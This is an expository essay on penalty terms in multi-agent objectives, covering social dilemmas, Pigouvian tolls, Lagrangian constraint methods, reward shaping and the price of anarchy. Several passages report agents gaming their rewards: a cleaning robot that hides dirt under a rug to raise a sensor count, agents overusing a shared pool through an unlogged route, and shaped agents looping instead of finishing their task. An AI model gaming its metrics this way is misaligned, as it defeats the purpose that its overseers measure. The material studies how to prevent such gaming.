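# Penalty terms in multi-agent objectives and the specification of collective priorities

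## Agents, rewards and penalty terms

In reinforcement learning and in economics, a penalty term is an amount that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward in proportion to something the designer wants less of. Penalty terms matter most where several agents share an environment, because an agent's reward usually omits some of its effects on the others. The textbook example is a factory that pays nothing for its smoke. In the 1920s, the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing such a factory by the amount of the damage. Developers of software agents often write the agents' rewards themselves, which a tax authority cannot do. But they must also turn a collective priority, such as fair use of a shared resource, into a formula that a computer can evaluate, and this can go wrong in many ways.

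### Agents and policies

An agent is a system that chooses actions and that someone has trained or designed to raise a numerical reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard set-up as a loop. The agent receives an observation of its environment, updates its internal state and picks an action; the environment then returns a new observation, and a reward function assigns a number to the action in the state where the agent took it. A policy is the rule that maps the agent's state to an action. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that look for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over everything that chance decides. For an agent that acts from step 0 to step T, the quantity to maximise is

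J = E[ R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

with s for the state, a for the action, R for the reward function and E for the average. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

This set-up relies on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can express anything we mean by a goal or purpose. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Any designer who uses a penalty term relies on some form of the hypothesis.

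### Games and equilibria

With several agents, the problem becomes a game. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines a game in the usual way, as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Here the players are agents, the payoffs are rewards, and the strategies are policies when agents act over many steps.

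*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that each agent's optimal performance in a game depends on the choices of all the others as well as its own, so no agent has a best policy in isolation. Theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. At least one exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be several. Because an equilibrium is only stable against changes by one agent at a time, the agents in it may all be worse off than they would be under a different set of strategies.

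### Ten agents and one resource

Suppose an organisation gives ten agents a fixed daily pool of credits to share for calling an outside software service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such a pool to illustrate how agents that each pursue their own objective can deplete a shared resource. Each agent can keep to its share or overuse the pool. An agent that overuses it gains 4, say because it finishes its own task sooner, but all ten agents, including that one, lose 1 each because credits run short later in the day. The overusing agent comes out 3 ahead, while the other nine lose 9 between them, so the group loses 6.

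If k agents overuse, each of them ends with a reward of 4 − k, each of the others ends with −k, and the ten rewards add up to −6k.

| Agents that overuse | Reward of each overuser | Reward of each restrained agent | Sum over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −30 |
| 9 | −5 | −9 | −54 |
| 10 | −6 | none | −60 |

An agent is 3 better off if it overuses, whatever the other nine do. The only equilibrium is therefore for all ten to overuse, which leaves each agent at −6 instead of the 0 it would have if all ten showed restraint.

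The psychologist Robyn Dawes analysed games of this kind in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). He defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In his "Take Some" game, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A red chip pays its holder $3 and costs every player, including the holder, $1. A blue chip pays its holder $1 and costs nobody anything. Each player earns $1 if all three show blue and nothing if all three show red, yet a player always earns $1 more by showing red.

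The loss of 9 that an overuser imposes on the other agents is an externality, the effect of one agent's action on others that its own reward leaves out. An externality creates a dilemma only if the total harm from the action exceeds the agent's gain, a condition Dawes adds in correcting Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herdsmen on a common pasture. In Dawes's example, a pasture supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, but with an eleventh they all shrink to 900. The herdsman who added the bull now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the total on the pasture has dropped from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. In the ten-agent example, the total harm is 10 and the gain is 4.

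Teams of language models can also deplete a shared resource, though not always for the same reason. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) play electricity users who shared a renewable reserve. They told each copy to maintain its own supply and did not let the copies communicate. All three model families preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its peak renewal rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 20%, requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the peak rate, and the average reserve fell below the level at which it renews fastest between rounds 5 and 7.

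Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested users would do at a discount factor of 0.95, and those users sustained the reserve. In the ten-agent example, by contrast, overuse is the best choice for a selfish agent. The language models behaved like impatient optimisers and damaged their own later supply. The simulation is stylised, and each model interacted only with copies of itself, but it suggests that a drained resource does not prove that the agents' interests conflict, because short-sighted agents can drain it too.

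### The penalised objective

A designer who wants less overuse can change what each agent maximises:

J_i′ = J_i − λC_i

The subscript i denotes one agent. J_i is the expected sum of rewards that agent i collects before any penalty. C_i is the expected total, over the same period, of the quantity that the designer penalises agent i for, such as credits over a limit or collisions with other robots. The penalty weight λ ≥ 0 is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of that quantity. J_i′ is the objective that agent i maximises once the penalty is in place.

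In the ten-agent example, J_i is the reward in the table, and C_i is 1 if agent i overuses and 0 otherwise. Overuse gains the agent 3 − λ. At λ = 1 it still gains 2, so the agent continues to overuse, but restraint would be the better choice if λ exceeded 3. A penalty therefore deters overuse only when it outweighs the gain, whereas a constraint is a limit that behaviour must respect whatever the agent stands to gain.

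Hao and colleagues write the general case as a transfer t_i(a), a positive or negative amount that the designer adds to agent i's payoff and which may depend on every agent's action. The penalty above is the case t_i(a) = −λC_i.

Designers sometimes add bonuses to a reward to make learning faster, a practice known as reward shaping. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball. Such an agent may learn to touch the ball, step away and touch it again, and never try to win. A theorem rules this out for bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state looks, s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it. The agent loses what it gained from reaching a promising state when it leaves, so going round in circles earns nothing and the best policy stays the same. A penalty term is meant to change the best policy, so its designer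 cannot rely on this theorem, which would rule out the wanted change along with any unwanted ones.

J_i and J_i′ each belong to one agent, while the collective objective scores outcomes for the whole group. Hao and colleagues write it as W = f(u_1, …, u_N), where the u's are the individual payoffs and f combines them, often as a weighted sum. In the ten-agent example, W is the plain sum of the ten rewards before any penalty. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, say that the agents act to improve their own payoffs, while the designers care only about the value of the collective objective. A penalty is worth having if it raises W, regardless of how much it deducts from the agents' rewards.

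### From purpose to reward

Even W is something a person had to write down. Designers translate what people want into what an agent receives in several steps, and the results of those steps are easy to confuse. The *purpose* is what the designer or the affected people want, whether or not anyone has put it into words. The *stated priority* is the sentence they agree on. The *metric* is the measured quantity that stands for the purpose. The *reward* is the number each agent receives. For the pool of credits, the purpose might be for the team to get as much useful work done in a day as it can, and the stated priority might be "no agent may overuse the pool". The metric might then be a count of overuses in the service's log, and the reward might be an agent's own task score minus a charge based on that count.

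Stating the purpose in a sentence can introduce an error. Suppose that one day an urgent job makes overuse worth 12 to an agent instead of 4. The harm is still 10, so the group would gain 2 if the agent went ahead. But the sentence forbids overuse, so an agent that follows it to the letter leaves the group worse off.

When the sentence becomes a metric, it leaves out whatever is not measured. If the log covers only one of two routes to the service, it does not count overuse through the other. All ten agents may overuse the service that way, and the metric then shows perfect restraint while the sum of rewards is −60. People usually call it metric gaming when agents raise a metric through behaviour that does not serve its purpose, but the gap in the log existed before any agent found it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues guarded against a gap of this sort in their study by also reporting physical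 consequences directly, including the reserve's lost capacity and the agents' use of fallback energy. Their main measure was how far and how long the reserve stayed below its most productive level.

A sound metric can still make a poor reward. Suppose the log records every overuse, and the designer penalizes each of the ten agents by one tenth of the group's total count. The ten penalties add up to the correct total, but an agent that overuses receives only a tenth of the intended penalty, and the other nine agents receive the rest.

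Tumer and Agogino ran an experiment that isolates an error at this last step. They placed 40 simulated rovers on a grid of 400 squares scattered with tokens of different values, with the most valuable in one corner. They measured success by the total value the group collected in 20 moves, which was a sound metric. In one version, each rover's reward was the value of the tokens it picked up itself, which is the natural choice for a single rover. The rovers learned to crowd towards that corner and competed for the same tokens, and the group collected less than rovers moving at random.

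### One designer or many interests

The formula J_i′ = J_i − λC_i is the same whoever the agents belong to. A penalty can be described as changing an agent's utility or as adding an incentive to a utility that stays fixed, and Tumer and Agogino regard the difference as mere semantics. They are right about the algebra, but in practice it matters a good deal who chose J_i.

When one designer trains all the agents for one goal, the designer also chooses J_i. The penalty is a number in a training program and harms nobody, so the only test of it is the behaviour it produces. The designer may not need a penalty. If each agent's reward is the sum of all ten agents' individual rewards, an agent loses 6 by overusing, and the dilemma disappears. Learning from this shared reward is harder in a large group, because each agent's own effect is hard to separate from everyone else's. If agents under a single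 designer still fight over a resource, someone gave them conflicting rewards or instructions, as in the energy experiment, where every copy was told to look after its own supply.

When agents act for different owners, each J_i is already fixed. An outsider can add a charge, which the owner experiences as a loss, but cannot change what the owner wants. Restraint by one side alone does not solve the problem either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that counterparties who do not hold back will quickly take more. In the ten-agent example, a single restrained agent among nine overusers ends at −9, while each overuser ends at −5.

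Someone must then have the authority to levy the charge and someone must pay for the monitoring. Dawes considered this the weak point of changing payoffs by reward or coercion, because both use up resources that the group could have kept, sometimes more than cooperation is worth. Coercion also seems to create or strengthen a motive to get around the rules. In his example, a collective farm pays a police agent, who could have been farming, to stop a worker selling produce privately. Hao and colleagues add a standard requirement from economics, that transfers among the participants sum to zero on average, so that the scheme needs no outside subsidy. A penalty inside a training program does not have to meet this requirement, because no money changes hands.

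When agents have separate interests, the designer may also be wrong about J_i. Dawes describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which groups of eight people played a dilemma game once for substantial sums. 72% of players cooperated when they could communicate, compared with 31% when they could not. The money favoured defection in both cases, so the players cared about more than the stated payoffs. A charge calculated from those payoffs alone would have been aimed at many people who were going to cooperate anyway.

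## What a penalty does to one agent's choice

### A price on harm

A penalty term subtracts λ from the agent's objective for each unit of the penalised behaviour, without limiting how much the agent may do. In the ten-agent example, each agent could only overuse or hold back, so a penalty either deterred it or had no effect. Many agents can choose how much of something to do, and the amount they choose then depends on λ.

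Suppose an agent runs a machine at level x, which brings it a benefit of 10x − x²/2 and causes x units of harm. An extra unit of x adds about 10 − x to the benefit, so each unit is worth less than the one before. Without a penalty the agent goes up to x = 10, where a further unit adds nothing. With a penalty it maximises

10x − x²/2 − λx

and stops where the extra benefit, 10 − x, has fallen to the price λ. Its choice is therefore x = 10 − λ, and a penalty weight of 6 holds the harm at 4.

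Suppose demand rises and the benefit becomes 14x − x²/2. The agent's choice becomes 14 − λ, so the same weight of 6 lets the harm double to 8. To hold it at 4, the designer would need λ = 10. Whether the doubling is a fault depends on what the 6 represents. If each unit of harm does damage worth 6, the agent is right to expand, because going from 4 to 8 units raises the benefit from 48 to 80 and the damage by only 24. If 4 units is the most that the surroundings can absorb, the penalty has failed. A fixed weight sets how much benefit the agent must get from its last unit of harm but, unlike a limit, lets the amount of harm vary with circumstances.

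### Limits and multipliers

A designer who cares about the limit itself can pose a constrained problem: maximise 10x − x²/2 subject to x ≤ 4. The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian,

L(x, λ) = 10x − x²/2 − λ(x − 4)

The agent chooses x to make L large, while the algorithm chooses λ ≥ 0 to make L small. If x exceeds 4, raising λ can lower L without bound, so the agent never gains by exceeding the limit. For any fixed λ, the term 4λ is constant, so the agent makes the same choice as under the plain penalty. But λ must now be solved for, and the solution is x = 4 with λ = 6. This value of λ, the Lagrange multiplier, means that relaxing the limit slightly would raise the best attainable benefit at a rate of 6 per unit.

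Algorithms usually find the multiplier by repeated adjustment:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(x − 4))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the agent is below it. After the rise in demand, with η = 0.5 and λ starting from 6, the agent's successive choices are 8, 6, 5 and 4.5, and λ climbs towards 10. The procedure doesn't require knowing the new benefit function. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a fixed penalty is the same procedure with the step size set to zero.

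If the step size is too large, λ and the agent's behaviour oscillate. At η = 2, λ jumps from 6 to 14, the agent drops to x = 0, λ falls back to 6, and the agent returns to 8, in a cycle that never ends. The average harm is exactly the permitted 4, but the agent causes twice that amount in every second round. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so an algorithm that minimises it exactly sets λ to zero whenever the agent is under the limit and to the highest permitted value whenever it is over. The paper's remedy includes a quadratic term that makes λ respond smoothly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows from control engineering. It treats the agent's harm as a quantity to regulate, much as a thermostat regulates temperature,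 and updates λ with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

### Charging only for the excess

A penalty does not have to start at the first unit. Suppose the agent pays only for harm above 4:

10x − x²/2 − λ·max(0, x − 4)

The agent incurs no penalty up to 4 units and gains from each one. Beyond 4, each unit adds less than 6 and incurs a penalty of λ, so any weight of 6 or more makes the agent choose exactly 4. After the rise in demand, any weight of 10 or more has the same effect. A weight of 20 therefore works in both cases, whereas a plain penalty with that weight would have stopped the machine. This is an exact penalty function, meaning that some finite weight reproduces the solution of the constrained problem.

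Squaring the difference makes the penalty smoother but no longer exact. With a penalty of ρ(x − 4)², the agent chooses x = 4 + 6/(1 + 2ρ), which is 6 at ρ = 1 and about 4.03 at ρ = 100. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) notes that the gap vanishes only as the weight goes to infinity, and that very large weights make numerical optimisation unreliable. It also argues that moderate weights can do well when the true multiplier is small. This is true in the example, where the 6 in the numerator is the multiplier, so a smaller multiplier would leave a smaller gap at the same weight.

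The augmented Lagrangian method uses both terms, λ(x − 4) and ρ(x − 4)². With λ at 6, the agent chooses x = 4 whatever the value of ρ, so ρ doesn't have to be enormous. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives this as the method's advantage over the squared penalty alone. A common alternative is a PI controller, which adjusts λ according to both current and accumulated breaches. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) connects the two methods, so a designer gets much the same result from either.

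Very heavy fixed weights can also slow learning. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which trains a model to repair damaged pictures, found that learned multipliers interfered less with the main task than large fixed weights did. Large fixed weights magnify the training signal from the constraints until it can overwhelm the signal from the main task.

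### Limits on average behaviour

The constrained Markov decision process is the usual constrained problem for an agent that acts over many steps. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a cost for each action in each state and a cap on the expected total cost. In the notation of the penalised objective, the agent maximises J_i subject to C_i ≤ D, where D is the cap.

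The cap applies to expected harm, so harm on a single day can exceed it. An agent that causes no harm on nine days and 40 units on the tenth meets an average limit of 4. A designer who needs the limit to hold in every state can let the multiplier vary with the state, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with a neural network.

If the states and actions are few enough to list, a computer can solve the problem exactly as a linear program. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the expected reward and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. Larger problems need approximate methods, which usually use a multiplier λ. Yu and colleagues object that every new value of λ defines a new reinforcement learning problem, which may take a lot of computation to solve even once, and that updating the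 policy and multiplier together can be unstable. Their method keeps the cap as an explicit constraint. At each step, it replaces the reward and cost with simple quadratic approximations near the current policy and solves the resulting small constrained problem.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

Finding the right λ is not always enough, because some policies are not the best choice at any λ. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies, whose daily reward and harm are (10, 10) for A, (5, 6) for B and (0, 0) for C. A plain penalty scores each policy as its reward minus λ times its harm.

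| Policy | Reward | Harm | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scores highest at every weight below 1, C scores highest at every weight above 1, and B never does. But if the designer limits harm to 6 and the agent must stick to a single policy, B is the best choice because A exceeds the limit and C earns nothing.

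An agent that can mix policies can do better than B by following A on six days out of ten and C on the other four, which averages a reward of 6 and a harm of 6. On a graph of reward against harm, B lies below the straight line from C to A, and maximizing a weighted sum can only single out points on the upper edge of the shape that such lines enclose. The mixture lies on that edge, but a fixed weight cannot single it out either, because at λ = 1 the learner is indifferent between A, C and every mixture of them.

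The mixture is acceptable if the limit is on average harm, but it causes a harm of 10 on six days in ten. If 6 is the most harm anyone can tolerate in a day, the designer needs B. A penalty on each day's harm above 6 gives A a score of 10 − 4λ and leaves B's at 5, so B scores higher whenever the weight λ is above 1.25.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base. One solution is to toss a fair coin at every move, which gives a third of the time in each place. The agent could instead maximize a reward of 1 for each step at base,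 λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, it returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If either weight is above 1, it stays forever in the region with the higher weight. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same reward, including the coin toss.

Reinforcement learning without constraints always has a best policy that is deterministic, but with constraints the best policy often has to randomise. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training. Their agent learns a best policy for every value of the multipliers, then switches policy as the multipliers rise and fall. Under standard assumptions, they prove that its long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one and that its reward is close to the best possible.

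Suppose, with the same three policies, that the limit is 6, η = 0.1 and λ starts at 0.9. The agent follows A, whose harm exceeds the limit by 4, so λ rises to 1.3. It then follows C, whose harm is 6 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.7. Over the next three days the agent follows A, C and A, which brings λ back to 0.9. In five days it has used A three times and C twice, which is the six-to-four mixture. Stopping the process and keeping only the latest policy would leave either A or C.

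Ramirez and colleagues give a static, deterministic example in which the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. Any penalty weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be. Plain multiplier updates do not converge, but with enough damping from a PI controller they reached the right answer at every limit the team tested. Mixing the two extreme solutions would do even better on average, as it did with A and C, but an operator would have to keep two trained networks, one of which breaks the limit whenever it runs.

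### The case against fixed penalties in deep learning

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, reports that developers typically balance aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness with a fixed weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues consider this the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, because no weight can reach some solutions and finding a suitable weight can take repeated training runs. In one of their experiments, they trained a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding the penalty weight took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

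In another experiment they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none landed on the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the nearest penalty weight that met the requirement. The team concedes that a finer search might well have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. The experiment shows that a workable step size is easier to find than a workable weight, not that no weight works.

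Their remaining argument is about accountability. If a company sets a limit of zero unsafe responses for a model, anyone can check whether the model complies, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. If the company uses a weight instead, an engineer can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. This seems to me the most durable of the three arguments, since better search methods would not address it.

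Ramirez and colleagues also accept several points against their position, but argue that none of them justifies turning a firm requirement into a trade-off. A penalty suits a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold, and moderate tuning of a weight often gives adequate results. Constrained training can oscillate, and damping the oscillation adds settings to tune. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data, although the same is true of a penalty.

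A direct comparison in language models partly supports their view. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two models to write shorter reasoning before answering mathematics problems. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and they subtracted λ·max(0, L/T − 1) from each response's score, where L is its length in tokens (pieces of words) and T is the target length. They penalised only the excess because a penalty from the first token would have kept rewarding ever shorter answers. In one version λ stayed fixed, and in the other it started at the same value and rose or fell with the average length.

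| Model and target | Version | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, target 4,000 | untrained for length | 15,727 | 33.1 |
| | fixed λ | 6,635 | 31.5 |
| | adaptive λ | 5,873 | 33.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, no target | untrained for length | 19,553 | 75.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, target 12,000 | fixed λ | 15,953 | 73.5 |
| | adaptive λ | 14,428 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, target 8,000 | fixed λ | 12,072 | 69.9 |
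| | adaptive λ | 12,042 | 70.1 |

The adaptive version produced shorter and more accurate output in two of the three settings, and the two versions performed almost equally in the third. Each comparison used a single fixed weight, so a better-chosen weight might have matched the adaptive version. Every trained model also exceeded its target on these competition problems, which it had not trained on.

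### When doing nothing becomes best

If a penalty is heavy enough, the agent's best choice is to do nothing. In the machine example this happens at λ = 10, where the penalty on even the first unit exceeds its benefit. If the true damage is 6 per unit, running at x = 4 would have produced a benefit of 32 against damage of 24, so the excessive penalty loses a net benefit of 8. In the three-policy example, any weight above 1 leads the agent to choose C, which earns nothing. An agent that is still learning is especially prone to inaction, because it can learn that doing nothing avoids the penalty before it learns how to earn the reward.

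Rescaling the benefits can make a penalty weight excessive even if the weight itself stays the same. If a programmer divides all the benefits by 10 to keep training stable and leaves λ at 6, the first unit of x adds at most 1 to the benefit and 6 to the penalty, so the agent shuts the machine down. If the programmer multiplies the benefits by 10 instead, the agent chooses x = 9.4, almost as though there were no penalty. A limit of 4 units of harm has the same effect on either scale, and only the multiplier that enforces it changes, to 0.6 or 60.

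*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks and recorded the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return. That weight was 1 in a navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 in two other tasks and 30 in the remaining two. A weight of 30 chosen for one of those last two tasks would be far too heavy in DarkRoom. These tests were meant to set an upper bound for an adaptive multiplier, so the adaptive method still needed some search over fixed weights.

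The reward in *LEASH* shows how over-penalising can remove the incentive to do the task. Li and colleagues set the minimum reward at −1, which a wrong answer receives whatever its length. At λ = 0.1, a correct answer eight times the target length still receives 0.3. At λ = 1, the highest value they allow, a correct answer three times the target length receives −1, so the model gains nothing by being right on a problem that needs that much reasoning.

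### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that reward-shaping bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) do not change the best policy. The score Φ is called a potential.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use a bicycle to show the danger of bonuses that are not based on a potential. The bicycle loses 1 per step and gains 100 at its goal. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together gain 1, so with no discounting the bicycle does better to repeat them for ever than to finish. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into a similar problem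 in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

In the proof, the discounted bonuses over a whole run add up to a term for the final state minus Φ of the starting state, because the terms in between cancel. The final term vanishes if the run ends in a state of zero potential, or if it goes on forever with discounting and bounded potentials. That leaves −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment.

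A penalty that the agent later gets back has no lasting effect, for the same reason. If an agent loses 3 units of reward on entering a risky state and regains them on leaving it, and there is no discounting, its best policy does not change.

One reward can contain both a shaping bonus and a penalty. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot whose sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The shaping bonus used a distance-based potential to guide the robot towards dirt and then towards the bin. A separate penalty, with its weight λ fixed at 2, applied each time the robot hid dirt under a rug. Hiding dirt raises the sensor's count by 1, so the penalty makes the net effect on the reward −1. With a weight of 0.5, the net effect would have been +0.5, and the robot would still have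 had an incentive to hide dirt. The shaping bonus could not have removed that incentive, however strong it was.

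## What a penalty does when several agents respond to each other

A single agent responds to a penalty by moving to a new best choice. Agents that share an environment also respond to one another, so a penalty moves the group from one equilibrium to another, and there may be several possible new equilibria.

### Thresholds for deterrence

The ten agents that share a pool of credits are an easy case. If the penalty λ for each overuse is above 3, it outweighs what an agent gains by overusing, so the only equilibrium shifts from all ten overusing to none doing so. The sum of their rewards, excluding penalties, rises from −60 to 0, and no agent incurs a penalty. If λ is below 3, all ten still overuse, and each ends with −6 − λ.

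A charge just above 3 deters ordinary overuse, but it is too low to reflect the full harm to the other agents. Suppose that one day overuse is worth 9 to an agent instead of 4. With a charge of 4, the agent still gains 4 after subtracting the charge and its own share of the harm, so it goes ahead even though the group loses 1. A charge of 9, which equals the full harm to the other nine agents, would deter it. If an urgent job makes overuse worth 12, the agent gains 2 under the same charge, and so does the group as a whole, so the agent rightly goes ahead.

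These figures assume that the designer detects every overuse. If the log shows only one in five, an agent that overuses loses a fifth of the fine on average, so the fine must exceed 15. In general, it must exceed 3/p, where p is the chance of detection. False alarms raise this threshold because they shrink the difference between the expected fine for overuse and the expected fine for restraint. If a restrained agent is also fined one time in twenty, overuse adds only 15 percentage points to the chance of a fine, and the fine must exceed 20. At that level, each restrained agent loses an average of 1 a day to mistaken fines.

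A rare fine is also hard to learn from. If overuse is fined one time in five, an agent that overuses the resource five times has about a one-in-three chance of never being fined. It may conclude that overuse is never fined, even though the average fine is large enough to deter it.

Sometimes the log records an overuse but not which agent was responsible. The designer can then fine the group for each recorded overuse and split the fine equally. With ten agents, the one responsible bears a tenth of the fine, so the fine must exceed 30 for that share to exceed 3. If the log also misses four overuses in five, the fine must exceed 150.

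Suppose instead that the group pays a single flat fine of 40, or 4 per agent, if anyone overuses. An agent that overuses alone gains 3 and loses 4, so universal restraint is an equilibrium. But if someone else overuses, the fine is due anyway, and an agent still gains 3 by overusing too. Universal overuse is therefore also an equilibrium, however large the fine.

### Pigou's two roads

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. Pigou's example of two roads shows how it works when that harm depends on what everyone else does. Many drivers travel between the same two towns. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

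The second road never takes longer than the first, so every driver chooses it, x reaches 1, and everyone spends an hour. The average time over the whole crowd is

x·x + (1 − x)·1

which is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. Half the drivers should take the slow road, but none of them gains by doing so.

If driving a road with traffic x takes time ℓ(x), an extra driver delays each driver already there at a rate ℓ′(x), so the total delay to others is x·ℓ′(x). Economists call a toll equal to this total a marginal-cost toll. On the second road ℓ(x) = x, so the toll is x, and time plus toll is 2x. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when 2x = 1, which gives the best split, x = 0.5.

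Each driver on the second road now spends half an hour and pays a toll worth another half-hour, so no driver feels better off than before. The whole improvement, an average of a quarter of an hour per driver, is in the toll revenue. A city would have to return or spend that money before its drivers benefited. A training program doesn't need this step, because its designer cares only about the time.

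A fixed toll of 0.5 would produce the same split but would not adjust when travel times change. If roadworks lengthen the slow road to 1.2 hours, the best share on the second road becomes 0.6. A toll equal to x produces that share, while the fixed toll produces 0.7.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any arrangement could achieve. Tolls affect which outcomes are equilibria but do not count towards the total cost. In Pigou's example the price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3, without the toll and 1 with it. For a whole class of games, theorists take the largest ratio that any game in the class can produce, so a value of 2.5 guarantees that the total cost at equilibrium is never more than two and a half times the minimum.

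Pigou's result assumes that no single driver affects the traffic. Under that assumption, marginal-cost taxes lead to optimal behaviour, as *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) notes. A team of ten software agents does not meet the assumption. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) studied games with a finite number of users, each large enough to change the congestion by switching roads. If n users share a road, the marginal-cost toll becomes (n − 1)(ℓ(n) − ℓ(n − 1)), which is the delay that one user causes to the other n − 1. They calculated the price of anarchy for roads whose cost is a polynomial in the number of users.

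| Highest power in the cost | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best toll set road by road | Best such toll that ignores current traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 | 18.36 |

The marginal-cost toll gives a worse guarantee than no toll at all in every row.

Two drivers are enough to show why. In an example from Paccagnan and colleagues, each stretch of road takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and the total time at the worst equilibrium is 2 minutes without tolls and 6 with them. The following layout produces those totals. Each driver has a direct road of one stretch and a detour of three, and the last stretch of each detour is the other driver's direct road. If both go direct, each spends 1 minute. If both take their detours, no stretch has more than one driver, so each spends 3 minutes and pays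 no toll. A driver who switched to the direct road would share it with the other, spend 2 minutes and pay a toll worth 1 minute, and so would gain nothing. Without the toll, that driver would save a minute by switching, and the other would then switch too.

The toll charges the driver for delaying someone who is on that road only because of a poor choice. This cannot happen with infinitesimal drivers, because the equilibrium is unique and the toll makes it the best outcome. With large users, the best outcome is still an equilibrium under marginal-cost tolls, but there may also be worse equilibria.

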